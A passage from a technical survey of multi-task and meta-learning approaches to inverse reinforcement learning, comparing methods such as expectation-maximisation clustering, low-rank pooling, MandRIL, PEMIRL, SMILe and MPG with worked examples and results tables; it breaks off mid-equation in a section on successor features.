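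Additional tasks in the same environment do not remove the shaping ambiguity, so when two populations produce the same behaviour, only the hyperprior can favour one over the other. In their experiments, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf limit the choice by using rewards that depend only on the state, are non-negative and sum to 1.

### Demonstrations without task labels

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat each demonstration as a separate task. Their model therefore needs no task labels, but it cannot use the fact that two demonstrations are of the same task. A robot that watches a household all day, for example, may record each chore several times without any labels showing which recordings are of the same chore.

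*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman et al., 2011) groups unlabelled demonstrations by the reward that best explains them. According to Gleave and Habryka, the method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group, given the current rewards. The second refits each group's reward, weighting the demonstrations by those probabilities.

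Suppose two groups are of equal size, and a demonstration has probability 0.08 under the first group's reward and 0.02 under the second's. It belongs to the first group with probability 0.8, so it counts as 0.8 of a demonstration in the first group and 0.2 of one in the second. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note that the observer must specify the number of groups in advance.

Choi and Kim (2012) remove that requirement in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* by using a Dirichlet process mixture, which always leaves some probability for a new group. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method repeatedly updates the rewards and the assignment of recordings to groups until both settle.

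Suppose nine recordings consist of six cup trips and three laundry trips. A typical setting gives the tenth a prior probability of 0.6 of being a cup trip, 0.3 of being a laundry trip and 0.1 of being something new. If the tenth recording is 20 times as likely under a typical new reward as under either existing one, the probability of a new group rises to 0.69. The setting controls how readily new groups form, so choosing it means making an assumption about how varied the tasks are.

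Gleave and Habryka point out that both clustering methods reduce the problem to several single-task problems and do not exploit similarities between the rewards of different groups. If only two recordings show the person feeding the dog, the observer has to infer the reward for that chore from those two, even if 50 others show her avoiding the same rug. Clustering therefore helps when the observer has many recordings of each chore but doesn't know which chore each one shows, and it does little for a chore with few recordings.

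### Penalising distance from the average reward

Gleave and Habryka assume that the observer knows which task each demonstration belongs to. They also assume that most tasks have reward weights close to the average across tasks. For task i, their method should maximise

log-likelihood of task i's demonstrations − (λ/2) × ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where θᵢ contains the task's reward weights, θ̄ is the current average over all tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss printed in the paper adds the penalty, but the printed gradient subtracts it. Subtraction is correct, since adding the penalty would push the tasks apart. The gradient from maximum causal entropy IRL gains one term:

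gradient = expert's feature counts − model's expected feature counts − λ(θᵢ − θ̄).

The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each task's weights, centered on the average, and a larger λ makes the prior narrower.

In the kitchen example, both demonstrations used the corridor, and without a penalty the weights for bare floor and rug kept moving apart. With the penalty, they stop where its effect balances that of the demonstrations. The table shows the resulting probability that the robot takes the corridor, calculated with average feature counts and θ̄ held fixed. In the second column, the other tasks have average weights of 2 for bare floor and −2 for rug. In the third, these weights are reversed.

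| Penalty strength λ | Other tasks avoid the rug | Other tasks favour the rug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The strength of the penalty hardly matters when the other tasks are similar, but when they are misleading, a strong penalty overrides both demonstrations and the robot crosses the rug nine times out of ten.

Gleave and Habryka's 9 × 9 gridworld has both kinds of situation. Reward A is positive for silver and neutral for gold, reward B is positive for gold and neutral for silver, and reward A+B is positive for both. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. The method receives no features and has to learn a separate reward for each square.

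The method needed only two demonstrations of the target task when it had 1,000 from each of the other tasks, while single-task IRL needed at least 50. One was enough in the method's best run, but several single-task runs still had negative total rewards after 100 demonstrations. Treating all the demonstrations as if they came from one task worked well for A+B but never achieved a positive total reward for A or B.

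Simple averaging explains this difference. If the target is A+B, the average of A and B correctly values gold and silver equally. If the target is A, the average of B and A+B values gold more than silver, which is the reverse of the correct order. The one or two target demonstrations then have to correct the prior, and in this experiment they did.

Gleave and Habryka tried penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With few target demonstrations, results varied widely between runs at both 0.01 and 1. They attribute the variation at 1 to a prior so strong that the outcome depended on which demonstrations of the other tasks the method happened to receive. A strength of 0.1 had the highest average and the least variation, and they used it for the main comparison. All three values gave near-optimal results by 20 demonstrations.

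The researchers could compare penalty strengths because they knew the true rewards. A robot with two demonstrations of a new chore doesn't know the true reward, but it could hold back some demonstrations of its earlier chores and test which penalty strength gives the best predictions of them.

All three tasks also used the same map, so a reward learned for one square had the same meaning in every task. Individual weights in a neural network have no such fixed meaning, and a small change in one can greatly change the reward. Gleave and Habryka therefore used meta-learning for larger problems.

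### Sharing a few basis functions

Tasks can have very different rewards and still vary in only a few ways. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Tran, Wan and colleagues assume that each expert's policy combines a few shared patterns in different proportions. Their method, like Gleave and Habryka's, requires knowing which expert produced each demonstration.

The method describes a policy by its logits. An action's logit is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a fixed reference action in the same state. In a house with 100 states and four actions, each expert has 300 unknown logits, so 100 experts have 30,000. If each expert's logits are a weighted sum of the same four basis functions, the observer needs only 1,600 numbers, with 1,200 for the basis functions and 400 for the experts' weights. The table of logits then has a rank of at most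 four, which is why the method is called low-rank.

The method has four steps:

1. Fit the basis functions and every expert's weights together, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible while penalising large values.
2. Choose a normalisation, because many rewards fit each policy. Tran and colleagues require the average reward over actions in each state to equal a known value, which is zero in their experiments.
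3. Convert each basis function into a reward by calculating how much of each logit reflects later consequences and removing that part. This is the expensive step.
4. Add up the basis rewards using each expert's weights.

The method can add up basis rewards in this way because Cao and colleagues' formula is linear in the logarithm of the policy once the normalisation is fixed. With four basis functions, the computationally intensive step runs four times, whether there are ten experts or a thousand.

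This saving requires an approximation. The exact formula uses log-probabilities, whereas the method uses logits, and the two differ by a term that depends on the state. Up to a shaping term, the approximation adds a bonus to each state, which is larger where the expert rarely chooses the reference action. Tran and colleagues compared both versions in 12 settings. Each version recovered the rewards better in five, and the other two showed no clear difference. Their mathematical guarantees apply to the exact version, but their main experiments use the approximation.

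The shared basis functions let the observer infer what an expert would do in states where nobody has recorded her. Suppose one basis function is enough, so the ratio between two people's logits is the same everywhere, and their logits for taking the corridor out of the kitchen are 1 and 2. If the first person's logit for walking around the laundry-room mat is 3, the second person's must be 6, even if she was never recorded in that room. If both had been indifferent in the kitchen, with logits of 0, the observer could not have learned the ratio from their choices there, and the second person's logit in the laundry room could have been anything.

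Tran and colleagues' coverage condition generalises this example. It requires every error consistent with the low-rank structure to change the predicted choices for at least one expert-state pair in the data. At a minimum, the experts who visit each state must differ in all the ways the basis functions allow, and each expert must visit states that reveal all of her own weights. Two short trips may reveal only some of the four weights, and other people's recordings cannot supply the rest.

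To test the condition, Tran and colleagues deleted data from the experts who revealed most about one pattern. The error in that pattern grew as they deleted more observations, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number from other experts. How well pooling works therefore does not depend only on the amount of data.

They tested the whole method in a four-room grid with coloured objects, in a highway simulator, and in RecSim, a simulated recommendation system whose users tire of topics. The next table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an expert had never visited but other experts had. Each environment had 128 experts. An episode in the four-room grid lasts 100 steps, so 100 decisions there make up one full-length demonstration.

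| Environment | Decisions per expert | Low-rank method | Each expert fitted separately | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Pooling helps most when each expert provides little data. With this many experts, clustering does almost as well as the low-rank method on the highway, but with only eight experts and 100 decisions each, its correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.88 for the low-rank method. Tran and colleagues adjusted the true rewards to satisfy the normalisation before calculating the correlations, so the results don't show whether the normalisation would be right for a real person.

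The transfer tests used only RecSim, where the best possible policy could be calculated exactly. Showing users their favourite topic less often pushed them into states that their own data rarely covered. For every additional 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, two comparison methods lost 17.1 and 17.6 percentage points of the best possible return. The low-rank method showed no clear change (estimated gain of 2.6 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

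The method's running time grew in proportion to N^0.21, where N is the number of experts. Going from 8 to 128 experts therefore multiplied it by only about 1.8, while the time to fit each expert separately grew roughly 16-fold. At 128 experts, the method was 4 to 13 times as fast as fitting each expert separately with the same reward calculation.

An observer can also keep the basis functions fixed and fit only a new expert's weights. Learning the basis functions from 128 experts instead of 8 raised the correlation for new experts by about 0.15 in states they had not visited.

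All the environments and experts were synthetic, and four hidden features generated every reward. People's preferences may vary in more than four ways. Using too few basis functions made the results gradually worse, while using too many did little harm. Tran and colleagues list validation on real behaviour as an open problem.

### One expert whose reward changes over time

Similar assumptions can help when one expert's reward changes while she acts. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that explores, looks for water when it becomes thirsty, and then goes home. If the reward may differ at every time step, the observer must infer a reward for each step, as if each were a separate task.

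Shehab and colleagues' first assumption is sparsity, meaning that the reward changes only a few times. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending an interval as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. When no constant reward fits, it starts a new interval. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes.

Their second assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features. They place each step's reward in a column of a matrix and look for compatible rewards that give the matrix the lowest rank. Because that problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

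Tran and colleagues apply the low-rank assumption to policies and need a separate normalisation to select a reward. An observer can partly check this assumption because choices are visible. Shehab and colleagues apply the assumption to rewards and use it to choose among those that fit the behaviour. They therefore don't need to know the average reward in each state, but the simplest compatible reward may not be the true one. For example, if a person's reward changes halfway through a trip but a constant reward explains the same behaviour, Shehab and colleagues' sparsity method will not detect the change.

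The low-rank version transferred well in a 5 × 5 grid when Shehab and colleagues gave it the expert's exact policy. They learned the reward in an open grid, used it to compute new policies for grids with barriers or sticky squares, and measured how well these policies predicted an expert with the true reward. With barriers, the average log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward. With sticky squares, it was −1.244, compared with −1.222. Two earlier methods scored between −1.278 and −1.355.

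Learning from recordings was much harder. In tests of the sparsity method with five changes of reward over 50 time steps, Shehab and colleagues needed eight million recorded trajectories to find all the changes at the right times in every run. With 200,000 trajectories, the algorithm found only about one change on average. The algorithm estimates the expert's choices separately for each of the 1,250 combinations of square and time step, and allows for the uncertainty in each estimate. When the uncertainty is large, fewer changes are enough to explain the data, so two demonstrations would provide almost no evidence that the expert's reward had changed.

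## Training a model to infer new rewards quickly

The pooling methods work best on rewards that can be compared directly, such as a number for each square of a map. A robot with cameras needs a neural network to calculate the reward, and the weights of such a network have no fixed meaning to compare. Meta-learning instead trains a model on many tasks to infer rewards from a few demonstrations, adjusting it until the inferred rewards are good.

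Researchers have tried learning different things in advance: starting weights for the reward network, a network that infers the task from a demonstration, or a classifier that compares behaviour with a demonstration. The work on the first two dates mostly from 2018 and 2019. It used small networks in simple simulators, so its results don't measure what current models could infer.

### A starting point for adaptation

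MandRIL (meta reward and intention learning), the 2019 method of Xu and colleagues, looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps lead to a good reward. It adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method for learning starting weights that Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017. If θ stands for the starting weights and the loss L is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under maximum entropy IRL, each round of training works as follows:

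1. Pick a training task and draw a few of its demonstrations.
2. Calculate how often a soft-optimal agent would visit each state under the current reward, compare this with the demonstrations, and take a gradient step to the adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Draw other demonstrations of the same task and calculate their loss under φ.
4. Repeat this for several tasks, then change θ to reduce the sum of the losses from step 3.

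The change to θ in step 4 has to account for step 2, because changing θ also changes φ. Training therefore optimises the starting weights for performance after adaptation, rather than before it as ordinary pre-training does.

To see the difference, suppose the reward has a single weight w and there are two training tasks. The first has the loss 0.5w², so its best weight is 0. The second has the loss 0.1(w − 1)², so its best weight is 1, but its loss is flatter because its demonstrations contain less information about w. With α = 0.5, one gradient step moves w half of the way to the best weight in the first task and only a tenth of the way in the second. We assume that each task's held-out demonstrations give the same loss as its training demonstrations.

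| | Starting weight | First task after one step | Second task after one step | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| Meta-learning | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.049 |

Meta-learning starts closer to the second task's best weight because one step can't make up the distance there.

The starting weights act as the centre of a prior, and taking fewer gradient steps makes that prior stronger. Xu and colleagues cite Erin Grant and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that for a linear model a few gradient steps from θ find the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on θ. This is exact when the loss is quadratic. In the first task above, one step has the same effect as Gleave and Habryka's penalty with λ = 1, and three steps the same effect as λ = 1/7. Xu and colleagues call this interpretation a coarse approximation for deep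 networks. They also found that performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20 steps, even after training with only one, so in practice it helped to give the new demonstrations more weight than they had in training.

### Sprites and houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a family of top-down navigation tasks in which a network calculates the reward from the pixels. Each task uses three objects out of a hundred. One is the goal, and the other two are obstacles with a large penalty. The expert also prefers some kinds of ground to others. The demonstrations come from one layout and the test rearranges the same objects, so memorising the route doesn't help.

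With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did well and the other methods overfitted. Only a reward network trained from scratch matched MandRIL, and it needed at least 20 demonstrations. Networks that took the demonstrations as an additional input did well in the original layout but badly in the new one. MandRIL also beat the alternatives when the new task contained objects absent from training.

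The second test used simulated houses, where the agent had to walk to an object or place, or pick up an object and take it somewhere else. The reward network received first-person views with every object already labelled by type, which is easier than working from raw camera images. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and gave five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, over three runs.

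| Method | Pick and place, known houses | Pick and place, new houses | Navigation, known houses | Navigation, new houses | All tasks, known houses | All tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 89.7 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 48.1 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
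| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 56.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 82.6 |

MandRIL's overall rates of 77.3 and 82.6 don't match its results for the two types of task. In the other rows, the overall rate is close to an average weighted by the number of tasks of each type. The same weights would give MandRIL about 71.7 per cent in known houses and 79.9 in new ones, which would halve its lead over learning from scratch to about 6 and 3 percentage points. MandRIL still does better when the two types are compared separately, mainly on the harder pick-and-place tasks, where it leads by 9.9 points in known houses and 8.2 in new ones.

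The overall rates are higher in new houses for every method, largely because more of the tasks there are navigation.

Ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward to all the training tasks and then adapts it to a new task, did worse than starting from random weights in both experiments. A likely reason in SpriteWorld is that each object is the goal in some tasks and an obstacle in others. If an object is more often an obstacle, its average reward is negative, and training on the new demonstrations has to reverse this before the model can identify the object as the goal.

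MandRIL also requires known dynamics, meaning where every action leads, because step 2 calculates the soft-optimal policy for the whole environment. Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work. The same requirement helped MandRIL's main competitor, IRL from scratch, which evaluates the reward for every view in the house, 2,258 on average, to calculate a policy. Even five demonstrations of one task therefore give its network varied images to learn from.

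### Starting weights for adversarial training

In 2018, Gleave and Habryka tried to learn starting weights without known dynamics by combining adversarial IRL with Reptile, a relative of MAML. Reptile picks a task, runs several steps of adversarial IRL from the current starting weights, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. It takes less computation than MAML and needs neither held-out demonstrations nor derivatives of the adaptation step.

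Adversarial IRL trains a policy together with the reward, so using it across tasks also required choosing which policy to use when the task changed. One version started with a random policy for each task, and the other kept a separate policy for each training task.

They tested both on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley with a flag on each side. One flag gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100. When the reward flag was always on the same side, the method and single-task adversarial IRL both found near-optimal solutions. A handful of demonstrations was enough in that case, so there was little for meta-learning to improve.

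In the harder version, the good flag had a fixed colour but switched sides at random between episodes, so the expert drove left in some demonstrations and right in others. Single-task adversarial IRL didn't reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations. Reptile also failed, because it learns from the progress made within each task. Gleave and Habryka suspect the cause was mode collapse, a common fault of adversarial training in which the model reproduces only one of several kinds of example.

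They also found that the reward often fitted the policy trained alongside it so closely that training a new policy on the same reward failed from most random starting points, even when the original policy performed well. Such a reward is of little use to a robot that has to learn a new policy in another house.

### Inferring a hidden task from one demonstration

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, avoid adapting the reward network's weights at all. Their method, PEMIRL, represents the task by a hidden variable m, a short list of numbers that might come to encode where the cup has to go. It trains three networks together:

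- q(m|τ) estimates m from a recorded trajectory τ.
- f(s, a, m) calculates the reward for that task.
- π(a|s, m) is a policy for that task.

The training demonstrations can come from different tasks and don't need to be labelled or grouped by task. The dynamics can also be unknown, as long as the agent can practise in the environment. For a new task, the method infers m from one demonstration, puts it into the reward function, and trains a policy on the resulting reward.

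Simply adding m to adversarial IRL isn't enough, because the reward network could ignore it and learn one reward for the average of all tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the mutual information between m and the behaviour that the reward produces,

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)].

This measures how much a trajectory reveals about the task. With two equally likely destinations, it is zero if the reward does not depend on m and log 2 (about 0.69) if every trajectory reveals its destination.

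The exact probability p(m|τ) is too hard to calculate, so q has to stand in for it. This gives the method three aims, which it can combine using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another that is zero when they are equal. It minimises

−I(m; τ) + KL(expert's trajectories, model's trajectories, given m) + KL(p(m|τ), q(m|τ)).

The first term makes the behaviour reveal the task, the middle one makes it match the expert's, and the last makes q accurate. Written out, the first and last terms contain −log p(m|τ) and +log p(m|τ), which cancel. What remains of them is log p(m) − log q(m|τ), and the average of log p(m) doesn't depend on any of the networks. The method can therefore maximise

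−KL(expert's trajectories, model's trajectories, given m) + E[log q(m|τ)],

where the trajectories in the second term come from the model. If q can only guess between the two destinations, that term is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it always recognises the right one, the term is zero.

The method handles the KL term with adversarial training. For the other term, it infers m from a randomly chosen demonstration, runs the policy with that m, and trains q to recover m from the resulting trajectory. It also changes the reward function to favour trajectories from which q recovers m more easily than usual.

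On the maze described below, removing the information term lowered the score from −14.13 to −39.24. The size of m mattered less, and the method did better than its competitors whether m contained one, three or five numbers, although the tasks varied in three numbers.

### Imitation on ordinary tasks, rewards after a change

Yu and colleagues compared PEMIRL with one-shot imitation, which infers a task from one demonstration and acts on it without learning a reward. Both imitation methods in the table use a hidden task variable, and one adds a classifier that compares the agent with the expert. Each method received one demonstration of the test task. For the last two columns, the environment changed after the demonstration but the goal stayed the same. Either the maze's barrier moved to the other side, or the ant lost the use of its front legs. Higher scores are better.

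| Method | Maze | Ant | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot imitation | −6.68 | 218.53 | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| One-shot imitation with a classifier | −7.66 | 871.93 | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL's own policy | −7.37 | 846.18 | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on the imitation classifier | | | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | | | −9.04 | 152.62 |
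| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −5.37 | 331.17 |

Before the change, PEMIRL did about as well as the better imitation method. On two further tasks, it scored −27.16 at pushing a mug, compared with −27.56 for the better imitation method, and −74.17 at sweeping an object to a goal, compared with −87.06. Learning a reward therefore offered little advantage on ordinary test tasks.

After the change, all the ready-made policies failed, including PEMIRL's own, which still steered towards the side where the barrier now stood. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward went around the barrier.

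The comparison favours the new policy in one respect, since only that policy could train in the changed environment. However, such training requires a reward. When Yu and colleagues used the imitation method's classifier as the reward, the agent failed both tasks, because the classifier's output becomes nearly uniform by the end of its own training.

Using a single demonstration saves the expert's time, but the robot still needs a lot of training. Training took 5.4 million simulation steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million on the true reward.

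PEMIRL's reward has two terms, one that depends on the state and the task and one for shaping, as in Fu and colleagues' state-only variant. The disabled ant reached 46 per cent of the expert's score, close to the 41 per cent that Fu and colleagues had reached with demonstrations of a single task. The ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so the method only had to infer from the demonstration which one the expert wanted. The maze, pushing and sweeping tests used 100 tasks for training and 30 others, with new goal positions, for testing.

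*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the hidden-variable approach to games with very large populations, where the reward also depends on how the population is distributed. It too assumes unlabelled demonstrations and unknown dynamics.

### Matching behaviour without keeping a reward

In *SMILe*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) also condition a classifier and a policy on demonstrations of the task, but they aim only to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. They use the term "imitation learning" for methods that recover only a policy, even those that grew out of IRL. SMILe trains the classifier to summarise the demonstrations, and the policy uses this summary. The method needs training demonstrations grouped by task, and it has to run the agent in every training environment.

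One test compared SMILe with a meta-learned version of behavioural cloning. A simulated half-cheetah had to run at the speed shown in one to four demonstrations, with target speeds between 0.05 and 2.95. After training on four demonstrations per task, SMILe missed the target by 0.18 on average and cloning missed it by 0.93. With 64 demonstrations per training task, cloning was still off by 0.47. A small error can take a cloned policy into unfamiliar states, whereas SMILe trains in the environment and learns to return to familiar ones.

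A version that was never given the expert's actions did about as well, with an average error of 0.19. This matters for a robot that watches a person, because the robot can film where she goes but can't record the commands her muscles receive.

SMILe also adapted to new dynamics, but in an easier test than PEMIRL's. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the physics of a simulated walker and gave one demonstration from each new version. On a scale where 0 matches a policy trained only on the standard walker and 1 matches an expert trained on the new version, SMILe scored 0.71 and cloning scored −0.40. The demonstration showed how to walk under the new physics, whereas in PEMIRL's tests the environment changed after the demonstration, as it does for the robot that watches a person in one house and works in another.

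One experiment tested whether SMILe could combine information from several demonstrations. A simulated ant received two lists of four numbers and had to walk to one of two places, depending on which side of a hidden boundary the first list lay. Each demonstration revealed one correct answer. With one to eight demonstrations, SMILe chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, while cloning did no better than chance. Even an ideal learner would have made some mistakes, because eight answers can't exactly determine a boundary in four dimensions.

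### A reward for places the expert never went

In all these methods except MandRIL, the agent can practise in the environments of the training tasks. MandRIL needs an exact model of those environments. A company might have recordings of robots cleaning a hundred homes but be unable to send its new robot to any of them. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) assume the robot has many demonstrations of other tasks, a few of the new task, and access only to the new task's environment. Their method, MPG, uses a two-part reward.

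The first part is a classifier d that receives a demonstration, a state and an action. It estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would have produced that state and action. Training uses three kinds of pairs:

- a demonstration with a state and action from the same task, which the classifier should accept;
- a demonstration with a state and action from another task, which it should reject;
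- a demonstration with a state and action from the agent's own practice, which it should also reject.

This kind of classifier gives little guidance far from the expert's route, because it rejects every state there. If the robot ends up in the pantry, the classifier doesn't indicate which way leads back. MPG's second part therefore estimates the distance p(s) from each state to the nearest expert state. It makes p as large as possible while keeping it at zero in expert states and letting it fall by at most a fixed amount ζ in one step.

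Suppose the corridor that the person used is three steps from the pantry through one door and five through another. With ζ = 0.001, the longer route only limits p to 0.005 in the pantry, but the shorter one limits it to 0.003. The largest permitted value is therefore 0.003, which corresponds to the shortest route that the robot has found. The full reward for a step from s to s′ is

d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

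With Liu and Zhang's setting of λ = 100, each step towards the expert's route adds 0.1 to the reward, and each step away subtracts 0.1. Apart from the discounting, this second term is potential shaping with a potential of −λp for a fixed p, so it mainly speeds up learning. What counts as good behaviour depends on the classifier and on the states MPG treats as the expert's.

MPG also uses the classifier to extend the set of expert states, where p is zero. When the classifier's confidence that the robot is acting like the expert is high enough (at least 0.8 or 0.9), MPG adds the robot's state to this set. A few demonstrations can then mark out a larger region for the robot to return to, although a confident mistake by the classifier would extend the region in the wrong direction.

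### How well the two-part reward worked

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine tasks, all with varying starting positions and most with varying object positions. They used 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task, plus 200 of each of three to ten other tasks. For each task, the table compares MPG's success rate, in per cent, with that of the best of nine other methods.

| Task | MPG | Best other method |
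|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Stacking blocks | 61.6 | 25.9 |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1 | 66.4 |
| Locking a door | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Unlocking a door | 78.6 | 61.4 |
| Sliding a plate back | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Opening a door | 97.0 | 50.2 |
| Pulling a lever | 93.2 | 52.2 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 90.5 | 69.0 |
| Average | 81.2 | 56.5 |

The average lead is 24.7 percentage points, even though the right-hand column shows the strongest competitor for each task. The best single competitor, a behavioural cloning method conditioned on a demonstration, averaged 40.7 per cent. With this little data, direct imitation therefore did better on average than every competing reward-learning method.

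The lead is not reliable on every task. For locking a door, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 31.8 points either side of MPG's average, so a 5.6-point difference means little. On block stacking and plate sliding, more demonstrations didn't raise the success rate much above 60 per cent. Liu and Zhang suggest that these tasks need a better reward or a better learning algorithm.

PEMIRL averaged only 11.0 per cent, but this doesn't refute the 2019 results. Liu and Zhang gave each method a fixed amount of training, and PEMIRL had to use it to learn all the training tasks. They also started the other methods' policies from behavioural cloning, which PEMIRL's design didn't allow. The result shows that meta-learning takes a lot of training if the goal is to learn a single new task. That training is easier to justify when the robot will face many new tasks.

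In ablations, removing either part of the reward lowered performance, which supports dividing it. Without the other tasks' demonstrations, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the distance term alone, so the classifier was useful mainly because of what it learned from other tasks. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG still averaged 85 per cent over five tasks, but the standard methods reached 70 per cent and MPG no longer had a clear advantage.

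One competing method trained a similar classifier on recorded demonstrations and then kept it fixed while the policy learned. It averaged 14.6 per cent, because the policy learned to get high scores from the classifier without doing the task. MPG avoids this by updating the classifier on the robot's latest behaviour, but the finished reward then cannot train a new policy from scratch. MPG infers how to do the new task in its own environment, but unlike PEMIRL, it doesn't produce a reward that the robot could use in another house. It also requires all the demonstrations to come from the same kind of environment and the same kind of robot.

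### Learning the inference from known rewards

If the rewards of the training tasks are known, a network can learn to predict them directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to summarise a few trajectories and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and true rewards over many tasks. The method neither solves a reinforcement learning problem nor assumes a formula for how the expert chooses actions.

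A programmer can choose which states have known rewards so that they cover the places where the robot will later practise, including places that no expert visits. This addresses the same gap as MPG's distance term, but uses real information about the reward in those places.

Training on known rewards also helps with the shaping ambiguity, which demonstrations alone cannot resolve. If two rewards fit the same behaviour, the network learns which of them usually goes with such behaviour in the training tasks. Minimising the squared error makes the network predict the average of the rewards that remain possible, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting optimally for this average gives the lowest expected loss. Schwarzer and colleagues similarly proved that, with unlimited training data and under standard assumptions, their method does as well as any inference from the same behaviour could.

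They report that, in experiments on simulated robot arms, the inferred rewards were as accurate as the demonstrations allowed. Picking up and placing an object was the most demanding task because learning a policy for it required an exceptionally accurate reward.

Training such a model requires a collection of tasks with known rewards, which IRL was meant to make unnecessary. This is realistic when people demonstrate tasks that a programmer has already specified, such as taking a cup to a given room. Known rewards are harder to obtain for preferences that nobody has written down, such as how much to slow down near a dog.

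### How similar the new task must be

Most of these methods assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and most of their tests stay close to that assumption. SMILe was trained on running speeds 0.1 apart and tested on speeds halfway between them. In another SMILe test, an ant trained to walk in 32 directions had to walk in directions between them. PEMIRL's new goals were other positions in the same maze or on the same table. These tests show that a model can handle tasks that fall between known ones, which is a weaker ability than learning a new kind of task.

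Some experiments tested generalization a little further. MandRIL worked with unfamiliar sprites and houses, although the tasks still consisted of reaching goals and avoiding obstacles, or of fetching things. For block stacking, the MPG classifier learned from recordings of purple on green, black on blue and green on white. The new task, purple on blue, combined a top block and a bottom block that had each appeared in those recordings, but not together.

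MPG's other robot tasks are a stronger test, because none of the seven target tasks was used for training. However, many of them closely resembled tasks in the pool from which Liu and Zhang drew the training tasks, such as closing a drawer, closing a door, and pressing a button without a wall. Increasing the number of other tasks from two to four raised success on block stacking, but increasing it from four to eight did not. Adding tasks made almost no difference on lever pulling.

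Behavior outside the training distribution depends on the design. Suppose PEMIRL has trained on carrying cups to the bedroom and the study, and the person then carries one to the bathroom. Her route might have a probability of 0.001 under the bedroom task and 0.0001 under the study task. An accurate q would then give the bedroom a probability of 0.91, even though the route is unlikely under both tasks. The robot would pursue the wrong goal, and a second demonstration of the same kind would raise the bedroom's probability to 0.99.

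Unsuitable starting weights are, in principle, easier to correct, because gradient steps can keep moving the reward away from its starting point until it fits the demonstrations. Training then takes more time and more demonstrations, but with enough data the model may still learn the right reward. With only two demonstrations, though, the reward stays close to where it began.

None of these experiments trained a model on one family of tasks, such as navigation, and tested it on another, such as handling objects, so they don't measure how quickly performance falls as the new task becomes less familiar. A robot can still check for an unfamiliar task by inferring a reward from the first trip and calculating how probable the second trip is under that reward. If the second trip is far less probable than held-out demonstrations of the training tasks were under those tasks' rewards, the new task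 probably lies outside what the robot has learned.

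## Learning the space of goals before seeing the expert

The meta-learning methods need recorded behaviour from many other tasks, which somebody usually has to demonstrate. A robot can also prepare by exploring a house and pursuing various goals there, so that it learns where its actions lead and which goals are possible. A demonstration then only has to show which of those goals the expert is pursuing.

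### Successor features

Suppose every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w, with different weights w for each task. A policy's expected return is then the dot product of w and its feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The same holds for the return after taking action a in state s, so

Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀)·w + γ φ(s₁, a₁)·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w,

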